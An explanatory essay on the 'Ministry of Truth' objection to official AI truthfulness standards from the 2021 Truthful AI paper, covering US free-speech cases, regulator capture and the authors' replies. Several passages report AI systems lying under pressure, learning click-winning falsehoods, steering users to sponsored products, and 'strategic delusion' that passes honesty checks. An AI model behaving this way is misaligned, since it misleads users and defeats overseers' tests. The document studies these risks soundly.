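# The "Ministry of Truth" Objection to Official AI Truthfulness Standards

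## What the Truthful AI proposal would have official bodies do

The "Ministry of Truth" objection holds that any body with the power to rule on what AI systems may assert will become an arbiter of permissible opinion. The name comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a government ministry of that name produces propaganda. Critics raised it against a proposal in *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and six colleagues. Most of the eight researchers were at the University of Oxford.

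*Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems should meet a minimum level of truthfulness, called a truthfulness standard, and that some institution should check that they do. A standard counts as official when a public body sets or enforces it. The authors leave much of the rest open, including whether a government should have any part in it.

### Why AI falsehoods might need rules of their own

GPT-3, the language model that Evans and colleagues mostly had in mind, often said false things but did little harm, because people knew not to trust it and its mistakes were rarely both believable and important. The authors worried that its successors would choose the statements that best served some goal, such as making a sale. They call a false statement a "lie" when strong selection for the speaker's benefit produced it and little or no effort went into making it true. On this definition, a system can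 lie without anyone intending to deceive. For example, a company might train a system to get clicks, and the system might learn which falsehoods get them. The company may not notice, or may see little reason to fix the problem while the clicks keep coming.

Conversational systems raise a further worry because they can tell each user something different, whereas everyone who reads an article sees the same words. A system could tell the truth to people who know a subject well enough to expose a lie, and lie to those who know it least.

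The claim about selection has some experimental support. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience and chose the versions it preferred, and the researchers trained the two models on those. In nine cases out of ten, training increased misrepresentation, disinformation or other harmful content, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The rates were often low, though. One model misrepresented the product in 0.91% of its sales pitches before training and 1.43% after. The exception was the second model's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

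The part about personalised lies looks weaker. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain talk about politics with one of 19 models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is what the 2021 authors would have feared. But telling a model about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 percentage points of persuasion on average, and never more than one point. Models were more persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or things that sounded like facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly found that the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate ones did. So the likelier danger, at least in politics, is a system that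 makes many claims to everybody and gets some of them wrong. This hardly hurts the proposal, because a checker should find it easier to catch a falsehood repeated to everyone than one told to a single listener.

*Truthful AI* also gives a legal reason for new rules. Many laws against falsehood depend on whether the speaker intended to deceive, and it is unclear what that means for an AI system. The law can still apply to a person who deliberately makes a system lie, or who negligently fails to stop it, but Evans and colleagues expected this indirect approach to be weaker. They also pointed out that a firm that wants to lie at scale today needs employees to do it, and those employees can go to the press and may be personally liable. A firm using AI systems could lie at scale without them.

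Legal scholars disagree about how serious the problem of intent is. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, share the worry that if liability depends on intention, the use of AI might escape it, and they favour objective standards of conduct. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the impasse is only apparent. They argue that courts have always inferred and imputed intent, and can attribute an AI system's actions to identifiable humans behind it. If they are right, the case for special rules is somewhat weaker, although the point about accomplices still holds.

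### Truthfulness and honesty

The proposal depends on a distinction between truthfulness and honesty, words that people normally use almost interchangeably. An AI system is truthful if its statements are true, whatever it believes, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. Evans, in a call for research on the subject, gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. It would be honest but not truthful if it said so, and truthful but not honest if it said the Earth was round in order to do better on science quizzes.

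Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as the standard for AI, rather than the honesty we usually ask of each other, for two main reasons.

One was that belief is hard to check. In 2021 it was unclear whether a system like GPT-3 had beliefs at all, and a developer could help a system lie without failing an honesty test by building it so that nobody could interpret its inner workings. Researchers have since made some progress. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as whatever it consistently answers when asked neutrally. They then pressure the model to say something else, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement, and count a lie whenever the two answers conflict. Ten prominent models of the time lied in between 26.6% and 63% of cases. Larger models got more facts right but were no more honest. A tester can now measure honesty,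 in a rough behavioural sense, without examining a system's inner workings.

The second reason is harder to get around. A system that would gain by saying something false can obey a rule against contradicting its own beliefs by coming to believe the falsehood. Training that rewards both honesty and the false statement will push towards this by accident, and an unscrupulous developer could aim for it on purpose. "Truthful AI" calls the result "strategic delusion". The neutral questions of Ren and colleagues would not expose it as dishonesty. A thoroughly deluded system gives the same false answer with or without pressure, so it would score as honest but inaccurate.

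Systems made of many parts raise a related problem. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something her colleagues know to be false. We would say the company lied, even though she did not. A network of AI components could likewise lie without any single component contradicting its beliefs. A truthfulness standard can still hold the company that built the whole network to account.

Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as their standard, though they thought honesty could be one useful test among several. A tester can check honesty by comparing a system's statements with its other statements or its beliefs, but checking truthfulness means comparing its statements with the world, which requires someone to have a view about the world. Most of the later argument is about this drawback.

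### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

A rule that simply forbade false statements would be unworkable, and the authors amend it in two steps.

Nobody, including the people who enforce the rule, has a complete list of what is false, so the rule has to cover statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. *Truthful AI* calls these suspected falsehoods. What counts as unacceptable depends on the setting and on how confidently the system spoke. A statement that is probably true could still fail if the system presented it as certain. But a system could voice quite unorthodox views as long as it marked them as uncertain or noted that most experts disagree.

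Second, a penalty would be unfair if all the information available at the time supported the system's statement, or if the AI of the day could not have seen the problem. So the rule covers only suspected falsehoods that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. *Truthful AI* calls these "negligent suspected-falsehoods", or negligent falsehoods for short. Whoever judges negligence considers what information the system had, what contemporary AI could understand about the topic, and how strict the standards of the field are. They do not consider why the system made the statement or whether anyone came to harm. This is stricter than what the law generally requires of people.

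The rule is also quite narrow. It leaves a system free to stay silent or to mislead someone with true statements. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chat agent. When the researchers told the agent to push sponsored titles, 61.2% of its users picked one, against 22.4% of those who used search. The study measured steering, not falsehood, but a system could steer people a good deal without saying anything untrue. *Truthful AI* (2021) suggests that users might protect themselves by asking the system whether a knowledgeable third party would say it had been misleading them. If it had, a truthful system could not deny it. But people who notice no bias have little reason to ask, and fewer than one in four users of the agent promoting sponsored titles reported noticing any.

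### One statement and the people around it

Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells hats and says they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB, which is one part of it. Five parties could be involved with that claim.

The *developer* builds the system. Before anyone deploys it, a *certifier* may examine it as a whole, estimating how often it states negligent falsehoods and looking for the worst ones it can be led into. Certification is laborious. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand exchanges, the certifier needs thousands of test conversations to estimate that rate, and those have to resemble real customers' conversations. The certifier also needs some assurance that the system on sale is the one it examined. *Truthful AI* offers no general technical solution to that and falls back on audits with severe consequences for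 cheating.

The *principal*, here the hat shop, decides where to use the system and may set its objective, presumably to sell hats. The *user* is the shopper who reads the claim about ultraviolet light.

If the shopper doubts the claim and reports it, an *adjudicator* takes over. Adjudication happens after deployment and can concern either the single statement or the system that made it. The adjudicator needs a record of the conversation. It uses some procedure for settling the facts to decide whether the claim was unacceptably likely to be false, and then decides whether an AI system should have been able to recognize this. One way to decide the second question is to see what other shopping assistants say about the same hats. If nearly all of them come closer to the truth or say that they don't know, the claim was negligent. A test based on the assistant's own abilities would instead give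 companies a reason to deploy systems that seem stupid.

The developer would be responsible for the falsehood if it built a system that does not reliably aim at saying true things. The shop would be responsible if it told the system to exaggerate or gave it a misleading product description. Possibly neither would be responsible if the system relied on an outside source that it had good reason to trust, since the falsehood was then probably not negligent. Penalties would rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood, and a certified system could lose its certificate.

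In practice, one party will sometimes fill more than one of these roles, and some roles will be missing. A company might build its own sales assistant, making it both developer and principal. A scheme might have certifiers but no adjudicators, or the reverse. The authors saw some attraction in having both, because each can catch things the other misses. Certifiers examine a system before it can do damage, and adjudicators examine what it says to real people.

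### What the authors left open

*Truthful AI* does not say that the certifier and the adjudicator in the hat example are government offices, though it is easy to picture them that way. It sketches a range of possible arrangements and says it "will not try to draw conclusions" about which is best.

A standard could be optional or mandatory. Under an optional standard, an evaluation body (any institution that certifies or adjudicates) would offer certificates to developers who applied, and the scheme would depend on customers preferring certified systems. A mandatory standard would apply to every system in some domain. The domain might be one app store, an industry such as AI used for sales in the travel business, or a whole country with licensed exceptions for people like researchers who need to study systems that lie. "Truthful AI" says that broader domains could bring greater benefits but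 also carry larger risks of harmful overregulation.

*Truthful AI* also leaves open who should do the judging. Technology companies could set up their own bodies or give the job to a department like the ones that moderate content on social media. Existing standards organisations, governmental or otherwise, could take it on. A government could set the required level of truthfulness and license private regulators to enforce it. Or the judging could be decentralised, along the lines of Wikipedia or a prediction market, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. The paper tentatively favours several bodies over one, at least early on, to guard against capture by people who want something other than accurate verdicts.

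A single state regulator with binding rules for a whole country does fall within this range, so the critics did not invent it. The proposal's reasoning also gives some support to such a regulator, because many of the hoped-for benefits arrive only when people can rely on what AI systems tell them, and that requires a standard most systems in a domain actually meet. Still, Truthful AI recommends a much smaller next step. It calls for experiments with trial institutions that certify or adjudicate within a tightly defined domain and change as they learn what works. One aim of the experiments is to find out whether standards for AI would stifle free discussion among humans.

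They were no bolder in *AMA on Truthful AI*, the public question session they held in October 2021. In one answer, the writer did not yet see any concrete regulation they would be excited to push, but would be surprised if opposing all regulation were the right course. Another answer predicts that some regulation will come anyway if AI systems keep deceiving people in new ways, and that it is more likely if existing laws on deception prove hard to use. A third says that the paper was written mainly for researchers whose later work politicians or chief executives might read when seeking advice, rather than for those leaders themselves.

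## The argument that a judge of AI truth becomes a judge of opinion

People who compare an AI regulator to Orwell's Ministry of Truth are usually expressing a fear about what the regulator would become. Few expect it to do what the ministry does in the novel. But the comparison carries some assumptions, so this section begins with what the ministry's staff do.

### Orwell's ministry and a judge of statements

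Winston Smith, the hero of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, rewrites old newspapers in the Records Department of the Ministry of Truth. When the government is about to cut the chocolate ration after promising not to, Smith replaces the promise in the archived newspaper with a warning that a cut was likely, and the original goes into a furnace. Other departments produce the public's news, films, textbooks and novels. Meyer (2026), in *When 1984 Was Fiction*, calls the ministry "a ministry of untruths". Its staff do not judge what citizens say. Citizens with the wrong opinions have to fear the Thought Police, who answer to a different ministry.

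Unlike Smith, the adjudicator in the hat example rules on one claim about ultraviolet light after somebody complains. It does not write its own brochure about hats, alter anyone's records, or stop people from saying what they like about hats. It also tries to get the answer right, whereas Smith knows that what he writes is false.

Critics who raise this objection have to explain how a judge of AI truth could become a judge of opinion. With AI, that change would be easier than it looks. A newspaper that loses a libel case may print a correction, but its old issues stay in the libraries. A developer that loses before an adjudicator would probably retrain its system, which would then give every user the new answer, and users would have no record of the old one to compare it with. If most people asked AI systems about most things, and every developer trained its systems to satisfy the same judge,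 that judge's verdicts would in effect decide what most people were told.

### The phrase in two American cases

American judges have used Orwell's phrase about government power over false speech in two well-known cases, neither of which concerned AI.

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a Californian water board, told a public meeting that he was a retired marine and had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. Both claims were false. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, wrote that upholding it would let the government compile a list of subjects on which it could punish false statements. He argued that this power "has no clear limiting principle" and that the country's constitutional tradition stands against the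 idea "that we need Oceania's Ministry of Truth", a reference to the state in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Three other justices joined Kennedy's opinion, two agreed only with the result, and three dissented, so the passage did not have majority support.

Nobody in the case disputed that Alvarez had lied, and Kennedy saw no room for argument about what Alvarez had meant. So this version of the worry applies even to a government that is always right, because it could still choose to punish lies about medals and ignore lies about something else. An AI evaluation body would also have to choose which claims to examine, and through that choice it could favour one side of a dispute without issuing a wrong verdict.

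Kennedy also complained that the law punished falsity alone, whether or not the liar stood to gain. The standard of negligent falsehood is open to a similar complaint because it covers falsehoods regardless of motive or harm. But it does require negligence, and it applies to AI systems. Evans and colleagues point out that people may care less about an AI system's right to lie than about their own.

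Justice Samuel Alito disagreed with Kennedy about the danger. He wrote that the law posed "no risk at all that valuable speech will be suppressed", and noted that even Alvarez's lawyer could not name a truthful statement it might discourage. Both may have been right, since Alito was considering one law and Kennedy's plurality was considering the laws that could follow it. Congress did find a limiting principle, but only after the Court struck down the first law. According to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Alvarez*, the new act that President Obama signed a year later covers only people who lie about military service to get money, property or some other tangible benefit.

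In the plurality opinion, Kennedy suggested that the government could instead put a list of medal winners online, so that anyone could check a claim. This is a little surprising, because publishing an official version of the facts is closer to what Orwell's ministry did than prosecuting a liar is. But Kennedy accepted an official version as long as the government did not punish people for contradicting it.

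The other case is a weaker precedent than the phrase "Ministry of Truth" suggests. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued federal officials, alleging that the officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. On July 4, 2023, Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, wrote in *Memorandum Ruling on Request for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) that during the pandemic the government "seems to have assumed a role similar to an Orwellian 'Ministry of Truth.'" He added that the case was at an early stage and that he was assessing only the plaintiffs' likelihood of success. His order barred parts of the government from even encouraging the companies to remove protected posts, as Kokotakis described for the legal site Lawfare.

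FIRE, a free-speech organisation, welcomed the ruling and agreed that the government had "acted like a Ministry of Truth". In The Nation's *A Federal Ruling Restricts Oversight of Social Media*, a hostile critic concluded that the judge did not know what was in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The criticism has some merit, because the plaintiffs accused officials of pressuring private companies to take down other people's posts, which is bad enough if true, whereas Winston Smith's job at the Ministry is to rewrite old records.

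An appeals court narrowed the injunction, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, the majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake needed to ask for the order, because they had not shown that the government was behind the removal of their posts and was likely to cause more removals. The justices never decided whether officials had violated the First Amendment. But DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, points out that they thought many of the trial judge's findings looked "clearly erroneous".

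The Trump administration then settled the case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars three federal agencies for ten years from threatening five platforms with punishment over the plaintiffs' own posts. It contains no admission that the allegations were true, and officials may still tell the platforms that a post is false without threatening them.

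So this case doesn't prove that the American government became a ministry of truth, but the settlement does support a different criticism. DiResta argues that after the 2024 election the government and the people suing it wanted the same story on record. The court had paused the search for further evidence in February 2025, so the government reversed its position mainly because the president had changed. A truth body that answered to the president would be exposed to the same political pressure. However, the pressure alleged in the case came through informal contacts when no official body had the job of ruling on truth, so refusing to create one would not have prevented it.

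### The authors' own warning

When discussing how standards could go wrong, Evans and colleagues themselves write that a central institution setting the standards for true speech "has shades of authoritarianism", and they give Orwell's Ministry of Truth as their example. The worst standards they can imagine would stop people from finding things out in open-minded, varied and self-correcting ways. They therefore agree with their critics that the danger exists, but disagree about how large it is and what to do about it.

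The paper lists four ways to arrive at a harmful standard: incompetence, ossification, politicisation and capture. It says little about each, but they differ enough to explain separately.

An adjudicator can be incompetent without meaning any harm. One with too little money or expertise might not know that there is more than one kind of ultraviolet light, and so might approve the hat shop's claim or reject an accurate one. Someone who does know can point out the mistake, and nobody has much reason to resist the correction.

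A body's verdicts can ossify even if it did its job well. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A careful adjudicator in 1975 would probably have penalised a system for stating flatly that bacteria cause most of them. That verdict would have been fair on the evidence of the time, but harmful if it was still in force in 1995. Verdicts can persist out of inertia, or because nobody is responsible for revising them.

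In a politicised field, each side comes to see verdicts as wins or losses, and starts to choose judges it expects to rule its way. Each side may sincerely believe that its candidates are the fair-minded ones. Capture goes further, because those who control the body want something other than accurate verdicts. A political party might want to protect its record, or a company its product.

Evans and colleagues expect these failures to occur together, which seems right. The comparison with Orwell fits capture best and incompetence worst. A body that is only slow or badly informed is more like an old textbook than a ministry of propaganda, though it can still harm people who rely on it.

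### The argument in five steps

The objection is strongest when it does not assume that anyone involved starts out with bad intentions. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows everything that is true, so any body that rules on AI statements will sometimes be wrong.
2. Every test for falsehood leaves room for discretion.
3. Power over the verdicts attracts people who care which way they go.
4. Verdicts persist, because later judges follow earlier ones and because AI judges learn from them.
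5. So the body ends up policing opinion.

Few people dispute that the judges will make mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that every mechanism they can specify would make some. But random mistakes would only annoy developers and mislead some users, without favouring any opinion.

Discretion can bias evaluators' mistakes toward one side. Evaluators have to decide how confident a system sounded, how close a vague statement came to the truth, and how much risk of falsehood to tolerate. If one assistant says flatly that high minimum wages do not reduce employment, and another says flatly that they do, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators who cannot settle the question could treat confident answers as negligent and accept hedged ones. That rule would count against both assistants. But an evaluator who prefers one side might decide that the evidence for it justifies a flat statement, and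 mark down only the other assistant. Each verdict would look reasonable on its own. The evaluator could also examine only one of the two assistants, which is the selective power that worried the *Alvarez* plurality.

Evans and colleagues accept that powerful interests will press the evaluators for a particular verdict, and they observe that clear evidence does not prevent this. There are strong interests on both sides of the minimum wage question, where the evidence is ambiguous, but the pressure also exists over evolution and intelligent design, where the evidence is clear.

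The pressure should also grow with the body's importance. A body that decides what most AI systems in a country may assert is a much more attractive target for takeover than a certifier whose certificates customers ignore. This is a problem for the proposal because many of its benefits depend on wide adoption. Governments are interested in controlling what AI systems may assert, as the 2025 US order against "woke AI" showed.

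The critics' best example of how bias can persist comes from Evans and colleagues. In a politicised field, someone appoints sympathetic judges, human or AI, who give slanted verdicts. Later judges then rely on those verdicts, either by citing them directly or by using AI systems that the same body previously found to be truthful. The slant can last long after the original appointees have left.

Slant in the AI judges looks like a worse problem than bad precedent. Critics can find a bad precedent in the written record and a later panel can overturn it, but a slant that an AI judge has picked up from thousands of old verdicts is not recorded anywhere, and a second approved system might well share it. Evaluators may also not be able to do without AI judges. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Human experts could still do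 that on almost any question in 2021, but Evans and colleagues expected that to change. Evaluators would then have to rely on trusted AI systems to judge the other systems, or check how developers had trained those systems.

The remaining step, from lasting, slanted verdicts to the policing of opinion, is bigger than critics tend to admit. A rule against telling people that a hat blocks all ultraviolet light does not police opinion in any worrying sense. As a rough dividing line, Evans and colleagues would take it as a warning sign if AI systems could not express certain opinions no matter what caveats they attached. A biased judge who penalised only confident claims would not cross that line, because a system could still voice the unpopular view with a caveat.

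A critic can reply that the line is in the wrong place. If AI systems may state one view flatly but must surround its rival with warnings that most experts disagree, users will soon learn which view is approved. This requires no ban, and no abuse beyond the slanted verdicts themselves. An honest standard would treat a view that really is fringe in much the same way, so an outsider would struggle to tell a slanted standard from an honest one.

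### Whether it will happen or only might

People who use the argument often shift between concluding that an official truth body *will* end up policing opinion and concluding only that it *might*.

The weaker conclusion, that the body might police opinion, requires only that the body can be wrong, that it has discretion, and that the wrong people could get control of it. The damage doesn't have to last, since the wrong people can do harm while they are in charge even if their successors undo all of it. Evans and colleagues grant all three conditions.

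The possibility of abuse does not settle much, though, since food inspectors and judges might abuse their powers too. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy could rely heavily on the "mere potential" for abuse because, under American constitutional law, courts presume that a restriction on what people say is invalid and make the government justify it. Someone deciding whether to set a standard for AI has to ask how likely the abuse is, how bad it would be, and how that compares with leaving AI falsehoods alone.

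To show that the body *will* police opinion, a critic has to show that interested people will take control and that nobody will take it back. The second requirement matters because even a small yearly risk of capture accumulates if capture is permanent. Suppose a sound body has a 5% chance of capture each year, an invented figure. If capture is permanent, the chance that the body will be captured within 30 years is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and it approaches certainty over time.

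Now suppose that reformers have a 50% chance each year of restoring a captured body. Let *c* be the yearly chance of capture, *r* the yearly chance of recovery, and *s* the long-run share of time that the body spends captured. In the long run captures and recoveries balance, so (1 − *s*) × *c* = *s* × *r*, which gives *s* = *c* / (*c* + *r*). With *c* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.5, *s* is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. The interests and their yearly chance of capturing the body are the same in both cases, which differ only in how easily people can undo the damage.

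Nine per cent is worrying, since it means roughly one bad year in eleven, and slanted AI judges could prolong the harm after each recovery. But it is far from inevitable. The real rates are unknown and would depend on the country and on how the body was set up. Some early readers of the paper thought that nearly every influential evaluation body was already captured to some degree, which would mean a high *c*, a low *r*, or both. The paper's proposal that evaluators mark many verdicts as provisional and keep re-examining them is an attempt to raise *r*, and critics who say that a judge of AI truth will become a judge of opinion assume that such attempts will fail.

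### How certifiers and adjudicators would fail

A captured adjudicator would behave much like an ordinary censor, ruling on one specific statement at a time. Opponents could therefore publish a statement next to its verdict and ask people to judge for themselves, or collect a hundred verdicts and count how many went each way.

Such a body could also act quickly, penalising an AI system by evening for repeating an embarrassing story that broke that morning. The standard leaves a system free to stay silent, so the easiest response to a hostile adjudicator is to train the system to change the subject. Developers would do this on some topics before any penalty was imposed. The adjudicator would then have suppressed many statements without having to rule on them.

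A captured certifier would be slower and harder to catch. Evans and colleagues expect evaluation to guide developers, who might even use it directly as a training objective. If the certifier's test questions were slanted, systems would already have that slant when they reached the public. Users would see several competing companies' products agree, with no deleted post or penalty to reveal the slant.

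The slant might also spread beyond the subjects that the certifier tested. One commenter on the paper asked what an AI system would be trying to do once its training rewarded it for pleasing a biased judge. It might no longer aim at the truth at all. It could instead advance the judge's politics, perhaps through subtle choices in answers that seemed unrelated to politics, or it could reason from strange assumptions that happened to fit the judge's verdicts.

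A more hopeful view from the same discussion is that most questions people ask an AI system are uncontroversial. They ask about chemistry, or whether they will regret renting a particular flat, and a judge would have to be extremely biased to spoil those answers. This is reassuring about the average answer, but less so about the few important answers that the commenter worried a system might distort on purpose.

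A biased certifier seems more dangerous than a biased adjudicator, because people can at least read an adjudicator's decisions. To show that a certifier was biased, critics would need access to the test questions or an independent idea of what an unbiased system would have said. A developer could also train a system on an adjudicator's past verdicts, and bias that was visible in the verdicts would then be hidden in the system.

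### Certified systems and misplaced trust

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher known for his forecasts, raised a different worry in an online comment on the paper. He first considered what might happen without a standard. Developers would train AI systems to say whatever gets the most clicks, the systems would talk a lot of nonsense, and people would learn not to trust them. In time the systems would learn to deceive people or come to believe their own nonsense, but people would at least be on their guard.

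Kokotajlo then imagined that policymakers and chief executives read *Truthful AI* and liked it. They might build prestigious "Ministries of Truth" that worked hard to make AI systems "truthful", which in practice meant repeating the party line. The party line would sometimes be obviously false, so a system trained to repeat it would have to learn to deceive or else believe the falsehood. The result would be the same as before, but it would come sooner. Kokotajlo worried more that people would now trust the systems, because they would say the right things and have certificates from the right ministries.

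The harm comes from people believing certified systems more than they should. A purely voluntary scheme could cause it, even if dissenters could say what they liked and uncertified systems could stay on the market.

A captured judge would also undermine two of the proposal's selling points. Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty partly to prevent strategic delusion, but such a judge would bring it back, because believing the party line would be the easiest way for an honest system to pass. One of the main benefits they hope for is that people could justifiably trust what AI systems tell them, but if the judge is bad, people would trust the systems without good reason.

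Kokotajlo's comparison assumes that people are suitably wary of uncertified AI systems. The British persuasion experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since the methods that made its models less accurate also made them more persuasive. If people will believe confident AI systems anyway, a flawed certificate adds less danger, and even a mediocre judge might do some good by catching the most obvious falsehoods.

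The worry is harder to dismiss when the certifier is good at most of its job. If certified systems are reliable about hats, medicines and train times, people would be right to trust them on those subjects. But many would also trust them about the minimum wage, where much less trust is warranted. Someone who wanted to use the certifier for propaganda would therefore have good reason to keep it accurate on the other subjects.

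## The authors' case for setting standards despite the risk

Evans and colleagues accept much of the objection and agree that official standards are risky. They propose to reduce the risk with a narrow rule, verdicts based on evidence, and accountable judges. But they argue that having no standard would also be dangerous, and that one may emerge even if people refuse to design it.

### Rules that will come anyway

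Evans and colleagues expect the public to find widespread, damaging AI falsehoods unacceptable, so they think it "perhaps inevitable" that laws or other mechanisms will emerge to deal with them. Legislators who write such rules just after a scandal will probably rush, and the authors want people to have thought about the subject beforehand, partly to avoid "unconsidered kneejerk reactions". On this view, the risk of a Ministry of Truth is a reason to work on standards, because a government without a good design available may well adopt a bad one.

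They also argue for starting early, because AI systems may come to make vastly more statements than they do now and the first standards could set precedents for all of them, although a bad standard would set a precedent too. Lukas Finnveden, one of the eight authors, gives another reason in a later essay, *What's important in AI for epistemics*. People may be more willing to invest in a new way of finding the truth while they expect it to support what they already believe, and may oppose it if they first learn that it will contradict them. By the same reasoning, political parties should find it easier to agree on a judge of AI statements before it has ruled against any of them.

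### Kokotajlo's question

In October 2021 Kokotajlo raised his worry about certified systems in the authors' public question session, *AMA on Truthful AI*. He asked how they would decide whether politicians and chief executives inspired by the paper would increase or decrease the pressure on AI systems to believe false things, or to lie about what they believe. He also asked how they would weigh the benefits and harms of people trusting AI systems more.

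Evans said his reply would be partial. He mostly disputed Kokotajlo's view that, without the paper, governments and technology companies would leave AI truthfulness alone. He expected that repeated deception of new kinds, such as falsehoods tailored to individuals or falsehoods nobody intended, would lead governments to regulate or companies to regulate themselves.

He also doubted that people would learn to distrust AI systems by themselves, and gave four reasons:

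- A system that constantly says wild things is not much use, so developers will make most systems fairly truthful about uncontroversial subjects. On controversial ones, they will feel pressure to keep a system close to what its audience already believes.
- Some people will trust a system because it writes well, perhaps in a style adapted to them.
- Some people will not know that a machine wrote what they are reading.
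- Human charlatans keep devoted followers, not all of whom are fools, and an AI charlatan could experiment far more to find out what works.

A co-author added that Kokotajlo had described a real and harmful possibility, but was sceptical of arguments that we shouldn't fix a problem because people will then get complacent. The co-author thought that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to leave the problem alone, and that it is usually better to fix it and then deal with any secondary problem that comes up. The co-author also expected politicians and chief executives to start worrying about AI falsehoods within several years, whether or not they had heard of the paper, and hoped that their advisers would by then have read research that built on it.

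The point about complacency answers only half of the worry. Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, but that is a poor reason to get rid of seat belts. Kokotajlo also feared that the standards themselves would be faulty, since a bad judge would push AI systems towards falsehood. Neither author offered a way to tell whether the paper's influence would increase that pressure, or to weigh the harms of extra trust.

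Kokotajlo was nonetheless fairly satisfied. He wrote that he basically endorsed what the authors were doing, and he agreed with Evans that regulation was the likely default. He then asked whether regulation inspired by the paper would be better than whatever regulation would happen otherwise. He thought it plausibly would be, though mostly not very different. He also asked what Evans expected to happen by default and why it would be significantly worse, but nobody answered him in the session.

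### Whether talking about standards makes bad ones likelier

Evans and colleagues admit that drawing attention to AI truthfulness could lead to harmful standards or too much regulation. A paper that calls for standards might help bring about a bad one if an official standard is merely possible. If some official standard is certain to come, publicity can influence only its quality.

Whether the paper reduces expected harm depends partly on how likely an official standard already was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the paper there is a 50% chance of a standard that would do 10 units of harm on balance. The expected harm is 5 units. If the paper's publicity raises the chance to 80% and its advice cuts the harm to 7 units, the expected harm rises to 5.6 units, even though everyone took the advice. If a standard was already 90% likely and publicity raises that to 95%, the same advice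 reduces the expected harm from 9 units to about 6.7. The authors would reject the assumption that a standard does harm on balance. If a well-designed standard would do good, making one more likely is a benefit.

Joe Collman, who wrote a long critique of the paper, thinks such standards would do more harm than good if introduced soon. He expects systems that may not state falsehoods to mislead people in other ways, while their users trust them more. Collman accepts that if standards are inevitable, it makes sense to push for the least bad version, but he doesn't think that inevitability "should be conceded lightly". He thinks people who expect standards to do harm should first make the strongest case they can against them and try to persuade others. He would still want somebody to work on good designs in case that fails.

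This seems right but incomplete. Opposing a standard while designing a fallback is less contradictory than it looks, since defence lawyers often argue both that their client is innocent and that, if convicted, he should get a light sentence. But supporters of a standard can use the fallback design too, and may present it as proof that even the critics know how to set a standard safely.

The authors' prediction of "laws or other mechanisms" is also less specific than it sounds. Extending existing human norms to AI could fulfil it, without any official body that rules on what is true. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, one of them supported the claim that AI regulation was already under way by citing the European Union's draft AI Act. The draft would have banned subliminal techniques that were likely to harm people, and required developers to make sure that people knew when they were dealing with an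 AI system. Both provisions concern deception of a sort, but an official could enforce either one without deciding whether anything the system said about the world was true. A commenter on the paper suggested another possibility, which is to ban or regulate AI systems that developers have optimised for persuasion.

The same author did not think an official truthfulness standard was certain. Even if governments were bound to regulate AI in general, they might not regulate every part of it, and AI truthfulness, narrowly understood, was getting little attention. It might be where AI regulation as a whole had been five years earlier, when many people thought it wiser not to involve governments because nobody knew which policies would backfire.

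Later events have made the prediction look better. The officials behind the 2025 US order against "woke AI" are unlikely to have got the idea from a 96-page academic paper, so governments can evidently take an interest in what AI systems say without researchers prompting them. This weakens the worry about publicity. But not every country will necessarily end up with a truth body, and Collman's advice to argue against one still makes sense where the question is open.

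### Why customers might not get truthful systems

Evans and colleagues argue that markets will supply less truthfulness than would be best for everybody. Customers don't like being told false things and can take their business elsewhere, so someone who distrusts governments might prefer to leave the matter to them. But truthfulness is partly a public good, which means that some of its benefits, like those of clean air, reach people whether or not they have paid for it.

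Suppose, for example, that a shopper pays extra for a truthful assistant. She benefits by making fewer bad purchases. But she also passes on what she has learned to her friends and perhaps votes on the basis of it, and the other people who benefit have paid nothing. She has little reason to count their benefit when she decides how much to spend.

Developers face a similar problem. If people cannot tell true AI statements from false ones, they can avoid believing the false ones only by disbelieving the true ones too. A careful developer then suffers from its competitors' bad reputation and cannot create general trust in AI systems on its own.

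The authors compare this to corruption. Most people in a country would be better off if nobody paid bribes, but a company that stops paying them while its rivals continue may lose contracts. Individual good behaviour is therefore often not enough, so countries support it with laws and shared norms. The comparison is a good one, but it also helps the critics. Rulers have used anti-corruption campaigns to get rid of rivals, sometimes over bribes the rivals really took. A government could enforce a truth standard just as selectively, even if all its verdicts were correct.

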